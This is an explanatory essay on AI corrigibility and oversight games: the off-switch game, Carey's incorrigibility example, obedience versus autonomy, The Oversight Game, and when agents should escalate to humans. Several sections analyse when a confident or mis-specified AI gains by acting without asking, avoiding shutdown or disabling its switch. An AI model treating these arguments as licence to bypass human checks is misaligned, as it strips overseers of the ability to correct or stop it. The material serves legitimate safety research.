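A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, and it moves first. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer to the human, who either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

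A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for "expected value of". A robot that decides alone can only act if the action is good on average and switch itself off if it is not, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is the difference:

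Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

To see why Δ is never negative, separate the good outcomes from the bad ones. Let G be the sum of the good outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and let L be the same sum for the bad outcomes, written as a positive number. Acting is worth G − L. Deferring is worth G, because the human blocks every loss. Then

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(L, G).

A robot that would otherwise act saves L by deferring, and one that would otherwise switch itself off gains G. Neither amount can be negative. Δ is zero only if L or G is zero, which means the robot is certain the action does no harm or certain it does no good. A robot that is uncertain only about the size of U, for example because the action is worth either 1 or 1,000, therefore gains nothing by deferring.

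For the refund agent, G is 9.5 and L is 5, so deferring is worth 9.5, acting is worth 4.5 and Δ is 5. This Δ matches the value of a perfect check before subtracting the review cost, which the game leaves out.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example of Russell's in which an assistant, Rob, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob still has a reason to ask, but the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

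The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on U. If a random event such as lightning determined whether the robot was switched off, the action would go ahead with the same probability p whatever its value, and waiting would be worth p × E[U]. That is never more than the better of acting, which is worth E[U], and switching off, which is worth 0.

### A human who makes mistakes

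Now let the reviewer make the wrong call with probability e, on right and wrong refunds alike. Deferring is worth

9.5 × (1 − e) − 5 × e = 9.5 − 14.5e,

which is more than 4.5 only while e is below 5 / 14.5, or about 0.34. Beyond that point the agent does better for the shop by paying without asking. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, prove a general version of this formula that works for any beliefs about U and lets the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions.

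The limit on e depends heavily on how good the agent is.

| Share of refunds that are right | Best value without the reviewer | Value of deferring | Deferring pays while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 (refuse everything) | 9 − 19e | 0.47 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 − 14.5e | 0.34 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 9.9 − 10.9e | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 9.89 | 9.99 − 10.09e | 0.01 |

Once the robot is 99.9% confident, it no longer benefits from deferring to a reviewer who is right 98% of the time. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car should not give an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

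The value of deferring also depends on which mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 20, a clerk would approve only 62% of right refunds, worth 10 each, but under 1% of wrong ones, which cost 100. The clerk errs on 36% of all refunds, above the 34% limit, but deferring is still worth more than acting alone, at about 5.9.

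If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the value of deferring becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human responds to the true value. The second term is the value that would be lost if the overrulings happened at random.

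In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, which suggests that designers shouldn't make robots as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### What the value of deferring measures

Δ measures how much the human's information is worth to the robot's own objective, calculated with the robot's own beliefs. It doesn't measure how easily anyone can stop the robot. When the refund agent improves from 95% to 99%, Δ falls from 5 to 1, though the clerk and the switch are the same as before. At 90%, Δ is 9, so the least reliable of these agents has the strongest incentive to defer. A machine that cannot reach its own switch is easy to stop even if Δ is zero, but if it can lock the clerk out,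 its safety depends on whether Δ is positive.

Δ also falls if the robot can get the same information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this among the model's limits. The robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs from the other source and then decide for itself. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *updated deference*, raises the same objection to any plan to keep an AI controllable by making it uncertain about its values. The AI might do better to learn those values by watching people, and it would then have no further reason to defer to them. If the refund agent found a database that showed which refunds were right, Δ would be 0 from then on.

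Little is lost if the agent has correctly learned what the shop wants, but it is dangerous if the agent has finished learning and is wrong.

### Confident and mistaken

Suppose a programming error makes the refund agent count every payment as worth 10, including the wrong ones. The agent is now certain that every refund is good, so it calculates that deferring to a perfect reviewer gains nothing and deferring to one who errs with probability e loses 10e on average. The shop would still gain 5 per refund from a perfect check, but the agent no longer has an incentive to allow one.

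*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds a small game around such an error. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals while serving them. In Carey's game, a machine can choose a safe option worth 1 or a gamble that is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows how the gamble will turn out and gives orders. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at 54. The faulty machine gambles regardless of the human's orders, so it loses 50 in 5% of all games. These losses average 2.5 per game across all games, more than the other games can earn.

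Adding a shutdown button does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine expects to gain by carrying on. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe option and shut the machine down if it gambles anyway. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average, but it fails if the machine can take a detour on which the button does not work. Carey also tries giving the machine, on shutdown, the reward it expected from continuing. The machine then avoids the detour if taking it would lower its expected reward at all, but takes it if doing so would bring even a trivial gain.

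Carey argues that an off switch is needed when every other precaution has failed, so it should work even if the designers got the machine's beliefs and goals wrong. He would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, verified piece of the program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, so they and Carey disagree mostly about how likely such errors are. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI agents will by default treat their goals as settled, which would make the off-switch theorem irrelevant to most of them. It also acknowledges that training which rewards deference may instead make deference a stable habit.

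Even a machine with the right goal may have reasons not to ask. Neth points out that the theorem assumes the robot hears the answer correctly. Mishearing has the same effect as human error. When Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, a chance x of mishearing her makes asking worth 40.5 − 41x, so booking at once is the better choice if x is just over 1.2% or higher. The theorem also assumes that the robot values information, as any maximiser of expected value does if it is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information for fear of being misled. An agent that doubts its own updating may also avoid information, and such doubts would be reasonable because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

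### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the reward lost under the opposite policy, in which the robot always does as it is told. In the paper's model, a human who knows the goal gives an order at each step, sometimes a bad one, and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with following every order, so a blindly obedient robot has an advantage of zero. The paper proves that the best possible robot, which infers the human's goal from all the orders so far, never has a negative advantage and obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

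A robot can make fewer errors than its supervisor by pooling the supervisor's instructions. Suppose a clerk rules on the same kind of refund three times and errs 20% of the time, independently. A robot that follows the majority of the three rulings errs only 10.4% of the time, but it must sometimes disobey the latest ruling.

This works only if the robot's model of the human is roughly right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some things the human cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. For instance, a refund agent with no concept of fraud might attribute a clerk's refusals to carelessness. Robots whose models included everything relevant plus some irrelevant factors obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually still did better than a blindly obedient one. It is therefore safer for a robot's model to be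 too complex than too simple.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen the same action using its own model and only the order at hand. Under their estimation method, the ordered and chosen actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot assumes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when its model lacked something and no worse when nothing was missing. The researchers recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

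### When the machine knows something the human does not

In the original game the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and keep the rest, including a rational human and a shared goal. In their main example an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

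| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human must decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses; on 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human approves. The pair earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the pair earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

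If the human knows everything the assistant knows, always deferring is optimal, even if neither knows the full situation. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that the assistant may defer less when the human knows more. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks a human who sees only the first digit of the version number, and the pair earns 1. When the human sees the whole number, the assistant asks half the time, and the pair earns 4/3. They also give a case in which an assistant that knows less defers less.

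Letting the assistant send messages has a similarly uneven effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant is in one of three situations, two rare ones with probability p each and a common one. The number of different messages the assistant can send limits how much it can tell the human before it decides whether to wait.

| Different messages available | When the assistant defers | Average payoff |
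|---|---|---|
| 1 (so it can convey nothing) | Always | 7.5 |
| 2 | In the two rare situations, with total probability 2p | 9.75 |
| 3 | Always | 10.25 |

With two messages, the assistant can tell the human which rare situation has arisen, which is when the human's knowledge is most valuable. It has no third message for the common situation, so it acts alone then. Since p can be arbitrarily small, one extra message can take an assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring. With the payoffs that Garber and colleagues use, an assistant with two messages could earn the same 9.75 by always deferring and using one message for two situations. Reducing two of the penalties by a quarter breaks this tie in favour of deferring less, so the result stands.

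Under optimal play, more information or more messages never lower the payoff, but they can increase or decrease how much the machine defers to the person. Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that avoids shutdown for its user's benefit can still be a concern, because the payoff in the model may leave out things the person cares about. A machine that bypasses the person to raise that payoff could then do harm. They do not say how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

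### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does not rely on the machine's uncertainty at all. A *corrigible* agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down, and Nayebi's agent does so because waiting for the human is its highest goal. It has five goals, in this order:

1. wait for the human (+1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off);
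2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid effects that close off future options;
5. do the task.

The order is meant to be *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Nayebi gets this effect by adding up the five scores with very unequal weights, α₁ to α₅. If the task is never worth more than B or less than −B, one of the conditions is

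α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

For the refund agent, B is 100. If the three middle goals make no difference and α₅ is 1, any α₁ above 100 is enough to make the agent wait rather than act. With α₁ = 101, waiting scores 202 more than acting on the first goal, which outweighs the largest possible difference between two task outcomes, 200. Nayebi proves that in a single round the agent always waits, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth, and does the task as well as it can within those limits.

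Because waiting has its own reward, this holds however information is divided between human and machine, and however often the human errs. It has the drawback that Milli and colleagues describe. With a reviewer who is wrong 90% of the time, the refund agent still waits, and the shop loses 3.55 per refund when it could have earned 4.5. In the file-deletion game, the agent always asks. If it cannot describe the code, it earns 1 instead of 1.75. If it can, the human has all the facts and the pair earns 2, which is a good argument for combining deference with truthful reporting.

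Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. To guarantee that a corrigible agent does no harm on average, he has to assume that the human stops every action that looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful. These conditions come from *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt.

The design partly answers Carey's earlier objection, since a sign error in the task goal cannot outweigh the reward for waiting, although an error in the first goal still could. Nayebi shows that if the agent learns its goals from data, the probability of a violation in a single round is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning.

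The guarantee for many rounds applies only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, so it doesn't cover the planner for Sam's weekends, which used 0.8. The limit arises because each safety margin must exceed a quantity that grows with γ. The smallest margin is at most α₄, and the quantity is more than 8α₄γ / (1 − γ). Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever violate these rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

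Other designs make shutdown one of the machine's goals. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off, so that an AI capable enough to escape control would use that ability to shut itself down. One risk is that it might first create other powerful systems to ensure the shutdown succeeds. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot is uncertain what people want and has to learn it, as in the off-switch game, but it also has strict priorities. Under non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lesser good can make up for the loss of a greater one.

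## The Oversight Game: a machine that may ask and a human who may look

In the off-switch game, a machine that defers always gets the human's attention. But someone who supervises a software agent all day cannot check every step, so the agent may ask a question when the person isn't looking. *The Oversight Game*, by Will Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford, therefore models the human as choosing whether to look, while the machine chooses whether to ask. Each can learn from what the other tends to do.

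### Two choices at every step

The machine has a fixed, pretrained policy σ. In state s it proposes the action σ(s). An added control layer then chooses between *play*, which carries out the proposal, and *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses between *trust* and *oversee* without knowing the machine's choice.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
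| Machine asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human decides |

The human gets to decide in only one of the four cases, when the machine asks and the human oversees. The human can then keep the proposed action, replace it with another or shut the system down. If the machine asks and the human does not oversee, the proposal counts as approved, as at level 6 of the ten-level scale. If the machine plays, meaning that it acts without asking, the human has no veto. If the human always oversees and can only allow the action or shut the machine down, a single round is the off-switch game.

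Overman and Bayati give both players the same reward at each step:

reward = −λ (if the executed action is unsafe) − c_ask (if the machine asks) − c_over (if the human oversees).

λ is the penalty for an unsafe action, and the other two terms penalize asking and overseeing. Someone has to specify which actions are unsafe in each state, but the machine's original training reward can remain unknown.

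Take the refunds without a matching order record, 41% of which are wrong. Suppose a wrong refund has a penalty of 100, and asking and overseeing cost 1 each, so that a full check still costs 2. With a perfect reviewer, the expected rewards are:

| | Clerk trusts | Clerk oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −41 | −42 |
| Agent asks | −42 | −2 |

Asking and overseeing is the best combination, but playing and trusting is also a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. An agent that starts asking just wastes 1 if the clerk never looks, and so does a clerk who starts looking if the agent never asks. They could therefore go on losing 41 per refund even though they have exactly the same goal.

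The machine and the clerk are unlikely to get stuck if each sometimes tries the other option. If the clerk looks with probability y, asking instead of playing changes the expected reward by 41y − 1, so asking is worthwhile once the clerk looks more than about 2.4% of the time. The clerk faces the same threshold. If the penalty were only 10, the threshold would be about 24%, and two players who started out careless could easily stay careless.

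### Potential games

A *Markov game* is a Markov decision process with several players, whose choices together determine the rewards and the next state. It is a *Markov potential game* if a single quantity, the potential, tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes policy and the others do not, the change in that player's value equals the change in the potential. The players' total values can still be very different. Each player's value is the potential Φ plus a term U that the player's own policy cannot affect:

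machine's value = Φ + U_machine(human's policy),

human's value = Φ + U_human(machine's policy).

A game can fail to be a Markov potential game even when the players' interests are aligned in each state separately. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, give an example with two states. Player A receives 2 per step in the first state and player B receives 2 per step in the second, whatever they do, so they have nothing to disagree about within a state. But their choices determine the next state. In the first state, they stay if they choose the same option and move if they choose different ones, so A wants to match B and B wants to avoid a match. Because of this conflict, the whole game has no potential. Giving both players identical rewards in every state rules out this kind of conflict.

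Leonardos and colleagues also prove that if each player in a Markov potential game keeps adjusting their policy in the direction that improves their own value, the players come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, though it may not be the best one. Learning can be slow. Getting ten times closer raises the proven upper limit on the number of learning steps 100-fold if the players can calculate the best direction exactly, and a million-fold if they must estimate it from experience.

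### When acting alone does not harm the human

The first theorem in *The Oversight Game* concerns a machine that switches from asking to playing in one state, while everything else about both policies stays the same. If the game is a Markov potential game and the *ask-burden assumption* holds, a switch that does not lower the machine's value does not lower the human's value either. The ask-burden assumption is that the human gains nothing from being asked as such, so U_human is at least as high when the machine plays as when it asks.

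The proof is short. Because the human's policy has not changed, U_machine has not changed either, so any gain for the machine must be a gain in the potential. The human's value changes by the same amount plus the change in U_human, which is non-negative by assumption.

Suppose the shop pays the clerk 5 for each question, and the agent raises the potential by 1 when it switches from asking to playing. The agent gains 1, but the clerk gains 1 and loses 5, which leaves the clerk worse off by 4. The ask-burden assumption rules out such cases.

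The theorem is trivial when the two players have identical rewards, because their values are then the same number. Overman and Bayati's main example with differing values is a strict shutdown rule, under which the system always switches off if the machine asks and the human oversees. Shutdown is worth 0 to both players. A question reduces only the human's reward, and they assume that the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the machine.

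Suppose the action is worth 4 to the agent and 6 to the clerk, the clerk oversees half the time, and answering a question lowers the clerk's payoff by 1. When the agent plays instead of asking, it gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the clerk gains 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4. The theorem's conclusion holds here, but this game has no potential. In a one-step version, the potential would have to be the same in all three cases where the action goes ahead. It would also have to fall by 6 when the clerk switches to overseeing and by 4 when the agent switches to asking, although both switches lead to the same shutdown. An exact potential exists only if the action is worth the same to both players. The theorem then extends the case of identical rewards only by adding a penalty for answering questions, which falls on the human alone.

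The theorem also compares playing only with asking, and it holds the human's current policy fixed. If the clerk never looks, the agent's switch from asking to playing saves both of them 1, but the shop still loses 41 per refund. Overman and Bayati extend the result to a series of switches that each benefit the machine, but they again hold the human's policy fixed. The theorem therefore proves that the machine's switch does no additional harm, but not that its independence is safe.

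### Safety with the least oversight

The second theorem considers all pairs of policies that never lead to an unsafe action from a given starting state. If any exist, the pair with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing is an equilibrium among them, meaning neither player can lower the cost alone without giving up safety. This follows almost directly from the definition, since both players want the safe pair with the lowest cost and already have it. The theorem does not show that players who learn separately will find this pair, and the refund table shows how they might end up with a worse one.

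Eliminating all risk can also cost more than it is worth. If every wrong refund counts as unsafe, the only safe policy is to check every refund, even those with a matching order record. This costs 2 per refund. If the agent asks only about refunds without a record, the average cost is 1.1, including the cost of errors.

A designer can instead rely on a large penalty. Overman and Bayati give a condition under which every best pair of policies is safe:

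λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ) η),

where γ is the discount factor and η is the smallest probability of a violation under any unsafe pair of policies. For a single refund without a matching record, γ is 0 and the penalty must exceed 2 / 0.41, or about 4.9. The condition is harder to apply to longer tasks. If the players can randomise freely, they can skip a necessary question one time in a million, so η can be as close to zero as they like. The proof also counts the penalty in full whenever the violation happens, although discounting reduces a late penalty, so the threshold can be too low.

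A third theorem limits how much oversight can worsen the machine's performance on its original task. If each correction reduces the task's expected future reward by at most ε, compared with following the original policy, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 when γ is 0.8 and 10 when γ is 0.99. The limit applies to shutdowns only if stopping is nearly as good as continuing.

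### When rewards differ slightly

Suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part that is never larger than κ in either direction. Each player's total value then differs from the shared value by at most κ / (1 − γ). Comparing two policies for two players brings in this error four times. If the machine benefits from playing instead of asking, the human can therefore lose at most

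4κ / (1 − γ).

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 4. This guarantee does not need an exact potential or the ask-burden assumption. *Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2023) shows that the same kind of game is close to a potential game, in that a player's change in value differs from the change in the potential by at most 2κ / (1 − γ)², which is 20 for the same numbers.

Overman and Bayati also consider players whose total values never differ by more than δ. If the machine gains more than 2δ by playing instead of asking, the human gains too, but if the machine gains less than that, the human may lose.

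### Lava in a gridworld

The first experiment uses a simulated 10-by-12 grid with dirt paths, grass and a goal. Overman and Bayati trained a machine to reach the goal quickly, then put lava in three places along the paths. The machine's fixed policy, trained without lava, led straight through all three.

They then added the control layer and trained both players with the shared reward. The penalty was 50 for stepping into lava, 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and 0.05 for every step. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the best route, so each intervention replaced the proposed move with a random safe one.

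Violations fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training rounds. Interventions fell from about 50% to 28.2% of steps. The players learned to intervene near the lava and leave the machine alone elsewhere. In one place they intervened before the machine reached the lava, because a move onto the grass opened a safer route.

Asking whenever the next move led into lava would also prevent every violation if the human always responded. The players had the harder task of learning when to ask and when to look while still reaching the goal with the help of random moves. They succeeded, but needed an intervention in more than a quarter of their steps.

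In another run, asking reduced only the machine's reward, by 0.05, and overseeing reduced only the human's, by 0.5. The machine learned to ask in about 40% of steps and the human to oversee in about 32%, so in at least 8% of steps the machine asked and the human did not oversee. There were again no violations. The guarantee for slightly different rewards cannot explain this, because with κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 it only limits the human's loss to 200, four times the penalty for stepping into lava.

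### Two language models and 144 tasks

The second experiment is closer to how people use AI agents. It is based on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or payment services to carry out vague requests. Overman and Bayati used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to convert each scenario into a small Markov decision process with about ten states, about two of them risky. They used 114 scenarios for training and held out 30 for testing.

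In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to unlock a smart door for everyone invited to a party. Searching the user's email is safe. Choosing which guests to admit is risky because the assistant might give a stranger access to the house, and choosing how long their access lasts is risky because the user gave no end time. If nobody checks, the probability of a mistake is 80% for the first choice and 75% for the second, and each mistake carries a penalty of 40. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3. Completing the task is worth 30, a verified partial result 27, and stopping early for safety 6. If the human checks the guest list, the task has a 30% chance of stopping there.

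| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask or oversee | 30 − 0.8 × 40 − 0.75 × 40 = −32 |
| Ask and oversee at every step | 0.3 × (6 − 30) + 0.7 × (27 − 42) = −17.7 |
| Ask and oversee only at the two risky steps | 0.3 × (6 − 6) + 0.7 × (27 − 12) = 10.5 |

The paper gives about 21 for the last policy, apparently because its calculation leaves out one of the two checks and the chance of stopping early. The three policies rank the same either way. Overman and Bayati chose the cost of 3 so that both extremes would do badly.

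A language model also played the human. Both players used the same model, Qwen3, which has about 30 billion parameters, with a separate set of small trainable additions for each role. Over ten training runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The players' choices changed as follows:

| | Early in training | After training | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine asks in risky states | about 85% | 99.4% | 97.9–100% |
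| Simulated human oversees in risky states | about 85% | 99.8% | 98–100% |
| Machine asks in safe states | 40–50% | 3.9% | 0–19.3% |
| Simulated human oversees in safe states | 40–50% | 2.7% | 0–7% |

The models' instructions already directed the machine to ask when a task was ambiguous, risky or uncertain, and gave the simulated human similar advice. The description of a risky state could also identify the missing information, such as the end time for the guests' access. Training therefore mainly taught the models when a check was unnecessary. The improvement in risky states still matters, because a check requires both players. Assuming their choices were independent, the two coordinated on about 72% of risky decisions early in training and 99% afterwards.

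The experiment shows that two language models can learn to coordinate without sending each other messages, but not that an AI agent and a person would. The two players shared a model and saw nearly the same text, which makes agreement easier. Whenever both chose a check, it worked, so the simulated human never missed an error it looked at. Real users must also pursue their own goals while supervising, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. In their lay summary of *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati write that people who get too many questions stop giving useful answers, but their formal model applies the same fixed penalty to every question.

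### What the machine must recognise and report

The human cannot override a machine that plays, so safety depends on the machine choosing to ask. A machine that overlooks a danger, or does not pursue the shared reward, can play every time. Overman and Bayati describe their framework as a complement to monitoring methods for machines that may be working against their supervisors. A shop could add a separate off switch, but the theorems would not cover how well it worked.

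Someone also has to identify the risks in advance. In the gridworld, the designers knew where the lava was, and in the tool-use tasks Claude marked the risky states and estimated the probability of harm. Suppose the shop marks only refunds without an order record as risky, and a fraudster starts using stolen order numbers. The agent and the clerk would have no reason to check those refunds, and their measured violation rate could stay at zero while the shop lost money.

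Designers can choose the reward used to train a machine, but not a person's reward. If a clerk's manager cares only about speed, looking at a refund might reduce the clerk's reward by 50 because of missed targets. The clerk would then never look, even to prevent an expected loss of 41, and the agent would learn to stop asking. Identical rewards are therefore a much stronger assumption about a workplace than about two language models in a simulation.

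The Oversight Game also assumes that both players know the state. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, examines what happens when the machine knows about a danger that the human cannot see. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which makes the move worth −840 on average. With a sound bracket, it would be worth 430. The operator cannot see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects

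0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and lets the move go ahead. Asking would cost 100 and would not change her mind, so the robot does not ask. It probably drops the item or topples the stack, even though it wants what she wants.

The outcome changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it knows of a danger. The operator can then infer from a question that the bracket is faulty, and she stops the move however rare such faults are. In Tong's example, the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that she minds such accidents enough to stop it, but asking about a faulty bracket is still worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average.

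Without that understanding, the operator may learn from the accident, which has a 90% chance of happening on the first attempt. The robot could also ask knowing that she will ignore it this time, so that she takes its next question seriously. This works only if the robot stays silent when the bracket is sound, because she would learn nothing about the danger from its questions if it asked every time.

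## When an AI agent should ask: thresholds, review costs and tired reviewers

In the Oversight Game, an agent's question achieves nothing unless the person is looking at the time. It is simpler to start with a person who answers every question but whose time is valuable. The agent then needs a rule for which actions are doubtful enough to ask about. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive such a rule from two costs and measure how far language models depart from it.

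### The asking threshold

Suppose an agent proposes an action that is right with probability p. If it acts and is right, there is no cost. If it acts and is wrong, the error costs L. If it asks, a person spends time worth c and settles the matter correctly. Asking therefore costs c for certain, while acting costs (1 − p)L on average. The agent should ask when

c < (1 − p)L, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

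For the refund agent, c is 2 and L is 100, so the threshold is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. The 10 earned from a correct refund doesn't affect the threshold, because a perfect reviewer approves every correct refund and the shop earns the 10 whether the agent asks or acts. An agent that is right 95% of the time should therefore ask, and one that is right 99% of the time should act, which matches the expected values calculated earlier.

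The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 75% if an error costs four times as much as a review, 90% at ten times, and 98% at fifty times, as for refunds. An agent that is right 97% of the time should therefore still ask the shop about every refund.

The rule applies to each action separately. That is why the refund agent in the earlier example did best when it paid refunds with a matching order record, which are right 99% of the time, and asked about the rest, which are right 59% of the time. If the agent knew only that it was right 95% of the time overall, it would have to ask about every refund.

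### The cost of misplaced confidence

A real agent can only estimate p. If it always overestimates p by 3 percentage points, it stops asking at a true probability of 0.95 instead of 0.98. A refund that is 96% likely to be right then looks 99% likely, so the agent pays it and the shop loses 4 on average, when a check would have cost 2. An agent that underestimates p by 3 points asks too often. A refund that is 99.5% likely to be right looks 96.5% likely, so the agent spends 2 on a check to avoid an expected loss of 0.5.

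DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a steady bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Small biases do little harm because they change only decisions where the two options have nearly equal expected costs. If refunds are spread evenly over the probabilities around the threshold, doubling a small bias quadruples the extra cost.

For refunds, overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence. A needless question wastes at most 2, but failing to ask can lose up to 98 more than asking would. Greater underconfidence also adds no further loss once the agent asks about everything, which here happens at a bias of only 2 points.

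The theorem assumes that some actions fall close to the threshold. With only the two kinds of refund above, any threshold between 0.59 and 0.99 leads to the same decisions. The agent would have to overrate the unmatched refunds by 39 points to pay them without asking. But if it underrated the matched ones by slightly more than 1 point, it would start asking about them unnecessarily.

### The thresholds language models use

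DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight language models would hand a decision to a person. The models predicted real decisions that people had already made: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model first made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

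All eight models asked less often as the stated accuracy rose, though the decline was uneven for several. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's choices and used it to estimate the accuracy at which that model would ask half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it asks half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
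| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would ask more than half the time even if it were certain to be right.

The prompts in this test did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. A threshold of 53% suits a task where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 92% suits one where it costs about twelve times as much. If the models used the same thresholds for refunds, GPT-5-mini would pay most of the unmatched refunds without asking and lose 41 on each, while Llama 3.3 would send most of the matched ones to the clerk unnecessarily. Neither the maker nor the size of a model predicts its threshold, since the two GPT-5 models are 38 points apart. None of the eight models was among the strongest by late 2026, so the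 individual figures will become outdated sooner than the finding that thresholds vary and need testing.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers removed the hint, recorded how often each model asked, and worked out which stated accuracy would have produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were 80% accurate and was 78% accurate, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on one set of loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 on one set of Wikipedia comments.

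Telling models the costs helped some more than others. When an error costs four times as much as a review, the right threshold is 75%. The researchers counted how often two models made the lower-cost choice under these conditions.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
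| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

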